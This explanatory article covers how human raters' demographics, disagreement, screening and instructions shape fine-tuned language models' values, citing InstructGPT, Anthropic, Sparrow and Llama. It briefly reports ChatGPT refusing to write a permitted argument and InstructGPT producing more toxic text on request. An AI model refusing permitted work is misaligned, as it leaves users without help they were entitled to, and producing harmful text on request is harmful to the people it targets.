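# How rater disagreement and rater demographics skew the values of fine-tuned models

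## How human ratings become a model's values

Developers train the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text. Fine-tuning then shapes how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses, what tone it takes and how it handles questions on which people disagree. Developers fine-tune models using example answers, written rules and ratings. Many of the ratings come from paid workers called raters (also labelers, annotators or reviewers), who read two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the best one, or grade each answer. All the raters whose judgments go into one model make up its rater pool.

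Some of these judgments have little to do with values, as when one answer gets the date of a battle right and the other gets it wrong. But a rater may also have to choose between two answers about abortion, or decide whether a joke about immigrants is offensive, and these judgments have no agreed correct answer. Fine-tuning turns a fairly small number of such choices into the general behavior of a product that people use all over the world. Research on rater demographics and disagreement tries to determine how much the product's values depend on who the raters were and on what the developer did when they disagreed.

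### From raw text to an assistant

A base model, which has only been through pre-training, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on fine-tuning. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 base model named George W. Bush and then went on to online gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. A fine-tuned version of the same model gave Bush's name and the dates of his presidency, then stopped.

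The best-known method for turning human ratings into a model's values is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes it in detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations, the answers they thought the model should give, and trained its base model, GPT-3, to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine answers that the model had produced, for some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked answer, and such pairs are called preference data.

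Nobody can rank every answer a model gives, so OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that the raters would probably like. OpenAI then trained the language model with reinforcement learning. The language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them without any human raters, and the training algorithm shifted the language model toward answers with high scores. A penalty kept the language model close to the version that had learned from the demonstrations, because a reward model is dependable only on answers that resemble the ones it was trained on.

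So the raters' judgments reach the finished model through a reward model that roughly approximates them. In one test, InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the raters whose data they were trained on about 72% of the time, close to the rate at which the raters agreed with each other.

### One score for everybody

To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, a relative of the one that ranks chess players:

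P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, a rater has a 50% chance of picking A. The chance rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and to 88% if it scores two points higher. This chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and it penalizes confident wrong predictions most heavily.

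The formula includes the answers (and, in practice, the prompt) but not the rater. Fitting it to ratings means assuming that each answer has one true score, the same for everybody, and that raters disagree only because they read that score with some error. Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 70 of them choose A. The best-fitting gap between their scores is about 0.85, whether all 100 find the answers nearly equal and each would pick A seven times in ten, or 70 would always choose A and 30 would always choose B. In the second case, a model that always gives A fails the same 30 people every time.

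A popular shortcut removes the reward model without removing this assumption. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the goal that reinforcement learning already had, a high score with a penalty for straying from the starting model. For any set of scores, the model that best meets this goal has a known form. Take the probability that the starting model gives to each answer, multiply it by exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, this means that an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The shared term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and the 1952 formula becomes

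P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]))

where π(A) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer A, and π₀(A) the probability under the starting model. Nothing in this expression requires a separate scorer. The developer trains the language model directly on the pairs, making winners more probable relative to losers, with larger adjustments where the model has a pair in the wrong order. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is cheaper and simpler than reinforcement learning. It is still a Bradley-Terry fit, with one implied score per answer for all raters, so switching to it does nothing for the 30 people in the example.

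Training recipes have grown since InstructGPT. Lambert describes the fully published procedure for Tülu 3, which used about a million example answers, mostly written by other models, then about a million preference pairs, and then reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers software can check. Leading developers now run many rounds of training and do not publish full details. Checkable tasks such as mathematics leave little room for anyone's values, so a rater's outlook would be most likely to show in the preference data, which covers the tone and judgment that software cannot check.

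### Where raters come in

Decisions about raters could change the resulting model at four points in this process, most obviously in hiring. InstructGPT's raters were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, and raters in Lagos or rural Poland might have ranked some answers differently.

When only one person rates each item, disagreement among raters goes unrecorded. To save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's rating for most InstructGPT comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that several ratings per item would help identify the examples on which raters disagree, and where one model is therefore unlikely to suit all of them.

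Developers also instruct and correct raters. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions for InstructGPT's raters and settled hard cases in a shared chat room, so they counted their own preferences among those the model had absorbed. If raters follow such instructions and corrections, their backgrounds could matter much less. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow the preferences in their instructions or their own.

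Finally, conflicting ratings have to be aggregated, or turned into one training signal, and the choice of rule matters more than it may seem. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared five rules. Suppose three raters score an answer's toxicity on a scale from 1 to 5 and give it 1, 1 and 5. A majority vote records a 1. A rounded average records a 2. A rule that keeps only unanimous items discards the answer. Using only the first rater's score gives 1 or 5, depending on who came first. Only the rule that keeps all three ratings as separate training examples preserves the disagreement in the data, and even then a Bradley-Terry fit later pools the ratings.

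### How much do raters agree?

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same rating. For InstructGPT, it was 72.6% among the raters who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group who did not. Ouyang and colleagues considered these rates quite high for such a complex task, and noted that researchers on an earlier summarization project agreed with each other 73% of the time.

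The trouble with percent agreement is that two people who rate at random will also agree fairly often, and more often still if one label is much commoner than the other. Take two raters who each mark the same 20 answers as acceptable or harmful (the numbers are invented):

| | Rater 2: acceptable | Rater 2: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: acceptable** | 14 | 3 |
| **Rater 1: harmful** | 2 | 1 |

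The two raters agree on 15 of 20 answers, or 75%, but 14 of those are answers that neither rater called harmful. Of the six answers that at least one rater called harmful, they agree on only one.

Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from content analysis, corrects for this. It is defined as

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement here is 5 out of 20, or 0.25. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two ratings differ when drawn at random, without replacement, from all 40, of which 33 are "acceptable" and 7 are "harmful". That probability is 2 × 33 × 7 / (40 × 39), or about 0.30. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.25/0.296, or about 0.16. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these two raters agree only slightly more than chance would predict. If they had called about half of the answers harmful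 and still agreed on 15 of the 20, alpha would have been about 0.5.

Alpha also works with more than two raters, with gaps in the data, and with graded scales, where it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Social scientists commonly want at least 0.8 before they rely on a set of ratings, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard anything lower. Ratings of chatbot answers rarely meet that standard. If each side of a comparison wins about half the time, InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement corresponds to an alpha of roughly 0.45. Ali and colleagues, who collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, measured alpha for toxicity separately within six groups of raters and got values from 0.33 (conservatives) to 0.44 (Black participants). Across everything they asked about, raters differed on about 85% of items. That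 figure is high partly because a single step on a five-point scale counted as a difference, and because the answers came from a model without safety training, responding to prompts about gender that the team had drawn partly from attempts to provoke bad behavior. The alphas are stronger evidence that people who share a gender, an ethnicity or a political label still disagreed a good deal with one another.

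A low alpha, meaning low agreement among raters, can come from carelessness, vague instructions or real differences in values, and it is not possible to tell which from alpha alone. A high alpha does not guarantee that the ratings reflect what most people think, since forty raters from the same town and the same church might agree almost perfectly and still hold views far from everyone else's.

### Skewed against what?

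Value skew is a systematic gap between the values a model expresses and those of a stated reference. The reference may be a target population, such as the adults of a country, the people who use the model, or the developer's written policy. The gap is systematic if it leans consistently in one direction. If a model lands a little to the left of the public on one question and a little to the right on the next, the differences are noise rather than skew.

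A model's values can be compared with those of the general population, those of its users, or the developer's policy, and these standards can conflict. Suppose 60% of adults in a country support the death penalty, a chatbot's users there are younger and only 35% support it, and the developer's policy tells the model to take no side. If the model argues in favor in 60% of its conversations, it matches the country but favors the death penalty far more than its users do, and it breaks the policy whenever it offers an opinion. If it declines to take a side, it follows the policy but matches neither group. Hiring better raters would not resolve this conflict, because someone has to choose a standard before anyone can judge whether the raters represent the right group or follow the policy.

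Developers' statements suggest different standards for judging a model's values. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) uses the company's policy as the standard. The guidelines told reviewers not to favor any political group, and the company called any biases that emerged anyway "bugs, not features". A year earlier, Ouyang and colleagues had distinguished the raters, researchers and paying customers whose wishes shaped InstructGPT from the wider public that the model might affect. The customers were not typical even of users, because OpenAI had admitted them from a waitlist that began with its own employees. A customer who builds a product may also want people to spend more time on it than those people would like.

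A population's views are not always the right reference either. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should be able to identify the misconception, but should not repeat it in half of its answers on the subject. Matching the public makes sense, if at all, only for questions of value, and people do not always agree on which questions those are.

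Even a large skew relative to a well-chosen reference may have little to do with raters, because a model's values have other sources. Pre-training text contains its writers' opinions, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models pick up some of those biases before any reviewer sees an answer. Developers can also use written rules to set a behavior in advance, whatever raters would have preferred. In methods that use AI feedback, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model does the rater's job of judging answers, using written principles. To trace a skew to the raters, researchers need to change the raters while keeping the text, the rules and the training method the same.

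## What developers have disclosed about their raters

Knowing who was in a rater pool helps researchers determine whether it skewed a model. Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind (an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company) published figures on the people whose ratings trained their models, mostly in appendices. They have published very little of this kind since, so much of what researchers write about rater demographics is based on surveys completed by about 20 contractors.

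### Four early rater pools

The oldest of these figures come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a project that had little to do with values. The researchers trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts, using raters' choices between pairs of summaries. They hired raters through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling companies, and sent them an optional, anonymous survey. Of the 21 people who answered, 43% were White and 62% were women. By nationality, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. Nobody was 60 or older. The researchers published the results because they thought that, on tasks where people disagree, the raters should include members of the groups a model will affect.

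OpenAI ran a similar survey for InstructGPT, and 19 of its roughly 40 contractors replied. Of those, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and seven other countries had one person each. About three quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they could not legally hire by demographic criteria, and they picked people largely on a screening test. Despite the range of nationalities, about 96% of the prompts were in English, and raters sometimes used a translation service for simple prompts in languages they did not speak.

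The nationality percentages come from a small sample. They match 18 answers, so 22% is four people and 17% is three. About 22 contractors gave no nationality, so the Filipino share of the whole pool could have been anywhere from 10% to 65%.

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a review of developers' public documents, misreports the survey of InstructGPT's raters when it describes them as "based predominately in SE Asia (53%) and U.S (17%)". The 53% is the share of respondents (10 out of 19) who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, and the 17% is the share with American nationality. None of the published survey questions covered where people lived. Ouyang and colleagues do write that their raters mostly lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, but they give no figures. The 53% is a little odd even for ethnicity, since only four respondents, all Filipino, had a Southeast Asian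 nationality. The published list of ethnicities had no South Asian category, so the Bangladeshi respondents probably chose Southeast Asian as the closest option.

Anthropic's raters for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) were mainly US-based workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, with some from Upwork. Anthropic also tried workers from other countries but judged from spot-checks that their data were considerably worse, and acknowledged that it had not studied this systematically. Workers chatted with the model and at each turn chose the more helpful of two replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so their own views could influence their choices more than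 under detailed instructions.

Anthropic's researchers found that roughly 20 of their workers accounted for about 80% of the data. The dataset eventually held some 160,000 comparisons, so if that share held throughout, each of the 20 made about 6,400 choices on average. According to Chalkidis's summary, 68% of the workers were White, men and women were almost equal in number, and about 80% were 45 or younger.

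DeepMind set the narrowest criteria for choosing raters. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) reports that raters for the research chatbot Sparrow had to be UK residents who spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. Of these raters, 81% were White. Google had 116 people rate the safety of its chatbot LaMDA. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan and colleagues, 2022) reports that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among them and warns that the group might not reflect the chatbot's users.

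| | OpenAI summarization, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 | Anthropic assistant, 2022 | Sparrow, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source** | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues; demographics from Chalkidis | Glaese and colleagues |
| **People** | 21 survey replies | 19 survey replies, about 40 raters | About 20 raters behind some 80% of the data | Percentages only |
| **Nationality or residence** | 45% American, 30% Filipino | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | US residents | UK residents |
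| **White** | 43% | 32% | 68% | 81% |
| **Women** | 62% | 44% | About half | 54% |
| **Age** | 67% under 40 | 74% under 35 | About 80% aged 45 or under | 48% under 35 |
| **University degree** | 85% | 89% | Over 70% | 100% (required) |
| **Agreement among raters** | 72% | 72.6%; 77.3% among held-out raters | – | 67%, choosing from three answers |
| **Agreement between raters and researchers** | About 73%; 77% on one subset | – | About 63% | – |

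The rater pools differed so much in nationality and ethnicity that the typical rater was different at each company. The pools were most alike in education, with a far higher share of graduates in every pool than in the adult population of any of the countries the raters mainly came from.

The agreement percentages in the table can't be compared directly, because chance agreement depends on the number of possible answers. Two people choosing at random will agree half the time with two answers, but only a third of the time with three. Sparrow's 67% therefore reflects more agreement than the same figure would for a choice between two answers. Glaese and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44 for Sparrow, and 72% agreement on evenly split pairs gives about the same value. After correcting for chance, raters agreed with one another about equally well on Sparrow, InstructGPT and the summarization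 project.

Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers 63% of the time, a rate Bai and colleagues called poor. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead gives 63% as the agreement rate among the annotators, which makes Anthropic's raters look more divided than OpenAI's. The closest comparison is with the summarization project, whose raters agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time across the training data. Some of the gap may come from the material, and some from training, since OpenAI had trained those raters to match its researchers' judgments and Anthropic had not. In the summarization project alone, agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest.

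### From demographics to values

Demographic tables are most reliable for learning which groups are missing. Sparrow's pool had nobody living outside the United Kingdom and nobody without a degree. No one who answered InstructGPT's survey was 65 or older. If other research finds that older people judge certain answers more harshly, these figures help predict which way the ratings would lean, but they don't show whether the finished model leaned the same way.

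A survey of raters' demographics can misrepresent the training data, because some raters supply many more ratings than others. For example, if one man in a pool of five men and five women supplied 60% of the ratings and the other nine people split the rest equally, men would have supplied 78% of the data, even though the survey would show an even balance. Twenty people produced most of the comparisons in Anthropic's pool, so its data could have been distorted in this way.

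The traits in these surveys are also only loosely connected to values. None of the figures above covers politics or religion, which would probably predict how someone judges an answer on abortion better than age or nationality does. Even political labels are imperfect predictors, since Ali and colleagues found considerable disagreement among raters who shared one. Raters are also unusual members of their own groups. A Bangladeshi freelancer who has a master's degree, works in English and has passed an American company's screening test is not very representative of people in Bangladesh.

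Ouyang and colleagues also had their contractors tag the prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model, which gives a rough idea of how often values came up. About 7.7% asked for opinionated content, 6.9% involved sensitive content and 1.1% asked for a moral judgment. Not every prompt was tagged for every category, but if the 1.1% figure held for all 33,000 prompts, around 365 asked for a moral judgment, or about nine per contractor.

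Raters had few chances to put their moral views into the data. That may be reassuring, but it can also be a concern, because what InstructGPT learned from comparisons about answering moral questions came from a few hundred prompts, most of them probably rated by one person each. Two or three contractors with firm opinions could have made a noticeable difference. The tags also miss values that show up in ordinary requests, such as how blunt a letter of complaint should be, so 1.1% should be read as a lower limit on the share of ratings in which a person's outlook mattered.

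### Disclosure after 2022

In February 2023, OpenAI wrote that it was working to share aggregated demographic information about its reviewers, which it described as "an additional source of potential bias in system outputs". There is no sign that it did so. Chalkidis found nothing more about the hiring or background of raters in the OpenAI documents he surveyed, which run from GPT-4 to GPT-5. He could have missed a release elsewhere, such as in a blog post, but other researchers do not seem to have found one either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) still relies on the InstructGPT survey to describe OpenAI's raters. The only newer information it gives is that ChatGPT's users, in 193 countries, can now give feedback as well. More people might therefore influence the model, but the users who choose to rate answers may be no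 more typical than the contractors were.

Chalkidis searched the public documents of six model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen) for answers to ten questions, including who chose the model's objectives, how the company hired and prepared raters, and how much preference data it collected. He graded each answer from 0, for no information, to 4, for a complete account. Only early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama had high-quality documentation.

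The remaining disclosures give little detail. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta described testing annotators' reading, writing and understanding of its guidelines, but it did not give their number or demographics, and the tests may have applied only to people who wrote example answers. In its report on the first Gemini models, Google mentions considering gender, age and ethnic diversity "for certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but it gives no figures and does not say whether these initiatives included preference ratings. Chalkidis found nothing on hiring for Gemma or Qwen. In its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic briefly discusses outside companies that manage its data workers, whose tasks include choosing between model outputs and trying to provoke unsafe ones. People were therefore still rating Claude's answers in 2025, but the public does not know how many there were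 or where they lived.

*Decoding Alignment* is a working paper by a single author, Chalkidis, who also did the grading. Its latest update, in September 2025, predates the models of 2026. It is better evidence of what companies publish than of what they do, since a company may collect careful demographic data and keep it private. Chalkidis does not rule out commercial secrecy as a cause of the decline, but gives more weight to other explanations: newer reports focus on capabilities and test results, there may have been little new to report about human feedback, and models have taken over much of the work. Chalkidis also cites journalists who have reported since 2023 that companies outsource rating work around the world, mostly to poorer countries. The documents in the survey do not mention this, and the rater pools behind recent models may be very different from the four in the table.

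### When models do the rating

Developers kept collecting human ratings after they began to use AI feedback, in which a model judges answers by written principles. Meta collected about 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2, almost nine times as many as Anthropic had published a year earlier. But model-written material grew faster. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta wrote that "most of our training data is model-generated", and Chalkidis found the same of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Those statements cover example answers as well as ratings, so it is unclear how many of the ratings still came from people. Chalkidis found no account of whether or how human ratings were used to train GPT-5 and Claude 4. People outside the companies therefore don't know how much of fine-tuning still relies on human ratings.

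Cost is an obvious reason to replace human raters with models, and consistency may be another. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of whether assistants support their users' control over their own decisions, 468 online workers and OpenAI's o3 model scored the same 900 assistant responses, with about five workers on each. The alpha between o3's scores and the average human score was 0.58, compared with 0.32 between a single worker's scores and the average of the other workers. The researchers tended to side with o3 when they looked into cases where it and the workers disagreed.

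This was a test of scoring responses, and nobody trained a model on the results, but it suggests what a developer would gain and lose by switching from human raters to such a judge. A judge that stays close to the average is less noisy than one worker picked at random, but it is unlikely to reproduce the view of the one worker in five who had different values or saw a problem the others missed. With human raters, that worker's judgment has a chance of reaching the training data.

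AI feedback also moves influence from raters to the people who write the principles. Anthropic has presented this as an advantage because it makes the values explicit, whereas human feedback determines them implicitly. Anyone can read a principle taken from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, one of the sources for Claude's written principles, and object to it, which is much harder to do with a pattern hidden in 160,000 choices by crowdworkers. But the people who write the principles are a small group too, usually employees of the developer, and Chalkidis found that companies seldom explain who chose a model's objectives.

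AI feedback does not necessarily remove the raters' influence either. The judging model has to interpret a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer", and its interpretation depends partly on its own training, which may have included human ratings. For example, InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a clear answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility. If a developer used such a model as a judge, it might favor hedged answers and pass the habit on to its successor, even with no new raters involved.

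Companies can also reuse each other's old ratings directly. Anthropic publicly released its comparisons, as OpenAI had done with those from the summarization project. According to Chalkidis, Meta used both sets to start training Llama 2's reward models while it was still collecting its own ratings.

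## Screening, instructions and weekly meetings with developers

A rater's background affects ratings most when the rater is free to use their own judgment, and developers usually try to limit that freedom. They reject applicants whose judgments differ too much from the developer's, give written instructions to the raters they hire, and keep correcting them as the work goes on. If this calibration succeeds, raters from different countries should give similar ratings, and the model's values should depend more on the developer than on the rater pool.

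OpenAI described its process for ChatGPT in February 2023. Reviewers graded possible answers under written guidelines, and the company met with them weekly to answer questions and clarify its guidance. The guidance ranged from instructions about particular outputs, such as not completing requests for illegal content, to broader ones, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". OpenAI also told reviewers not to favor any political group, so it could describe any remaining political bias as a bug.

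### The rules for contested topics

OpenAI published this account while right-wing commentators were accusing ChatGPT of liberal bias, and it released the part of the guidelines on politics. The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reprints the main passage. OpenAI wanted the chatbot to describe some viewpoints people hold on a controversial topic, and to break loaded questions into simpler informational ones where possible. It did not want the chatbot to side with a political party or judge one group as good or bad. The controversial topics included abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights, according to Kopytoff's Fortune article *‘I can’t answer that’* (2023).

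If a user asked for an argument for something, the chatbot should normally write it. OpenAI's example was an argument for using more fossil fuels, which the chatbot should write "without qualifiers". The exception was for ideas, actions or crimes that had led to massive loss of life, such as genocide, slavery and terrorist attacks. For these, the chatbot could describe the arguments of historical people and movements but should not argue for them in its own voice.

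Under these rules, a reviewer who thinks fossil fuels are a disaster still has to prefer the answer that argues for them. But "some viewpoints" doesn't specify which viewpoints, or in what order. A reviewer who regards abortion as killing might think the loss-of-life exception covers arguments for abortion, while other reviewers would never consider applying it. The weekly meetings were presumably meant for questions like this, though OpenAI's post gives no examples of what was discussed.

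According to The Verge, one of the critics' complaints was that ChatGPT had refused to write an argument like the one in the fossil fuel example. Kopytoff notes that the guidelines date from July 2022 and that OpenAI revised them that December, after the launch. So either OpenAI added the example after people complained, or reviewers already had a clear instruction to allow such arguments and the model still refused to write them.

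Someone also has to decide which topics count as controversial before reviewers can apply a rule about them. The Verge gave the example of climate change, where many right-wing outlets reject the scientific consensus. If OpenAI treats the cause of warming as a controversy, reviewers should reward answers that describe both views. If it treats the question as factual, they should mark one of those views as false. Raters who followed their instructions perfectly would carry either decision into the training data.

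### How OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters

OpenAI's most detailed account of screening concerns InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful outputs, and they judged applicants on four criteria:

- **Flagging sensitive text.** Applicants marked which prompts and answers were sensitive, meaning likely to stir up strong negative feelings, for instance by being toxic, sexual or political. The researchers had labeled the same items and measured how often each applicant agreed with them.
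- **Ranking answers.** Applicants ranked several answers to each prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
- **Writing answers.** Applicants answered a small set of sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7.
- **Knowledge of different groups.** Applicants named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

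The cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for writing. They were soft, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively, using anonymized results.

A 75% cutoff is stricter than it sounds. On the earlier summarization project, OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. If the ranking test for InstructGPT was about as hard, some of those researchers might have failed it.

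The last criterion conflicts with the first two. Asking applicants which groups they understand could bring in people who notice things the researchers miss. But if such a person flags an insult the researchers did not recognize, it counts as an error on the flagging test. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many applicants they turned away or who those people were, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect was larger.

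### What a cutoff does to a rater pool

A hypothetical example shows how much a screening cutoff could change the mix of people who pass. Suppose applicants are split evenly between group X, whose members agree with the researchers on 85% of test items, and group Y, whose members agree on 70%. The test has 100 items, and applicants need at least 75 matches to pass. If each item is an independent trial, the binomial distribution gives pass rates of over 99% for group X and about 16% for group Y, so about 86% of those who pass are from group X.

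The screening has worked by the developer's usual measure, since average agreement with the researchers was 77.5% among applicants and is about 83% among those who passed. It has also removed most of the people who tended to see things differently, which the higher agreement figure does not show.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the gap between the groups:

| Group Y's agreement with the researchers | Share of Y who pass | Group X's share of the resulting pool |
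|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91% | 52% |
| 75% | 55% | 64% |
| 70% | 16% | 86% |
| 65% | 2% | 98% |

A gap of five points hardly changes the pool, while a gap of 20 points excludes almost all of group Y. In this example, making the test longer, and so more accurate, narrows the pool. With 400 items, the same 75% cutoff, and group Y at 70%, fewer than 2% of Y would pass, because a longer test leaves less room for lucky guesses.

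The narrowing is a loss if group Y disagrees with the researchers because its members find certain jokes more insulting, since the test then removes a point of view rather than errors made by people misunderstanding prompts in a second language. The pass rates are the same in both cases. OpenAI's flagging test deliberately included toxic and political material, which is more likely to reveal differences in values than, say, arithmetic.

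### Correcting raters after hiring

Raters who pass a screening test still have to learn what the developer wants, and that can change. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI revised their instructions during the project. They told raters producing training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations.

Suppose a user asks for a persuasive letter claiming that a vaccine causes autism, and a rater compares a fluent letter with a polite refusal. The rater should probably prefer the letter under the training instructions and the refusal under the evaluation instructions. The evaluation instructions allowed raters to choose a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, but not on high-stakes subjects such as medical advice. The same rater, with the same upbringing and politics,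 should therefore give opposite ratings in the two phases.

The training instructions may have affected the model's behavior. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps their models' greatest limitation was that they usually did what users asked even when it could cause harm. When a prompt told InstructGPT to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. We would expect this if the ratings put helpfulness first, but it could also come from better instruction-following in general, and the researchers did not report a version trained with the priorities reversed.

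OpenAI's closest documented contact with raters came in its 2020 summarization project. A previous team had found that its raters liked summaries the researchers thought were poor, and Stiennon and colleagues wanted to prevent a repeat. They defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments". They first compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few early raters, and wrote instructions for a larger group. New raters went through paid training, where they were sometimes shown immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers did not keep raters who were too slow or who agreed with them too rarely.

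The researchers continued to correct raters after that. About 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters and show them where they disagreed. Raters could ask questions in a chat room or during office hours. The researchers occasionally discussed disagreements with them in one-on-one video calls, and fired the lowest performers.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes 14 batches of preference data, which Meta collected weekly so that raters could compare answers from its newest model. More raters joined as the project went on. The schedule alone doesn't show how often Meta discussed the work with them. One of Meta's screening tests required 80% agreement with the company's own criteria, but the screening may not have covered the people who supplied preference ratings.

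Later projects describe calibration more briefly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) mentions that Meta gave annotators "systematic, actionable feedback" after checking their work. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish models, describes using individual reports and group debriefings to get annotators to interpret the guidelines the same way.

Old data also complicates calibration. Meta trained Llama 3's reward models in each round on all the preference data it had collected so far, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with their summaries. If a developer changes its instructions partway through such a project and keeps the earlier ratings, the reward model learns from ratings made under both sets of instructions.

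### Do instructions and meetings change the ratings?

The clearest evidence on instructions comes from an experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021). The researchers randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. A second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the second group's question with only a short definition.

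| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal judgment | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance in much the same way as Krippendorff's alpha. The short definition did not increase agreement, and annotators who had it disagreed over much the same posts as those using their personal judgment. Since Röttger and colleagues assigned the groups at random, the detailed guidelines probably caused the rise of about 20 points in agreement. With agreement at 94%, annotators' backgrounds can account for few differences in their labels, at least on these posts.

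Other sets of instructions may not have the same effect. InstructGPT's raters agreed only about 73% of the time, even though they had passed a screening test, received detailed instructions and could ask questions in a chat room. Deciding whether a tweet meets a written definition is a narrower task than ranking answers by overall quality, where raters have to weigh several goals against each other. Röttger and colleagues also measured whether annotators agreed, not whether they had understood the guidelines correctly, and did not train a model on the labels.

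Evidence on screening is weaker and inconclusive. The separate group of raters who checked InstructGPT's results came from the same vendors but, according to Ouyang and colleagues, had not taken the screening test. They still agreed slightly more often than the screened raters did, at 77% against 73%. This result doesn't support the test, but it doesn't show that screening lowers agreement either, because the groups may have compared different answers. In the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out data from raters with poor agreement rates did not improve the reward model. However, those raters had already met the minimum standard for joining, and leaving them out also meant training on less data.

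The same project provides the most suggestive figure on discussion. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. People tend to agree on a case they have just talked through, and the 95% figure does not show whether they would also agree on a new one, which matters more for training. Stiennon and colleagues also do not explain how they chose which cases to discuss.

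Stiennon and colleagues also worried that raters' standards might drift with experience. In most batches, they included comparisons between a baseline model's summary and one written by a person, and tracked how often raters preferred each. The rate stayed roughly constant over months of feedback. However, changes that cancel out would not show in a single average, and the raters had already been trained to match the researchers when they started.

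No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of weekly meetings on ratings or models. A suitable experiment would hire raters under the same rules, give them the same guidelines and randomly assign half of them to regular meetings. Researchers could then compare the two groups' ratings on new items and train a model on each set. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions affect the data and the resulting model. Without such work, OpenAI's report that it held meetings is credible, but it is weak evidence that the meetings removed political bias.

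### Removing a skew or creating one

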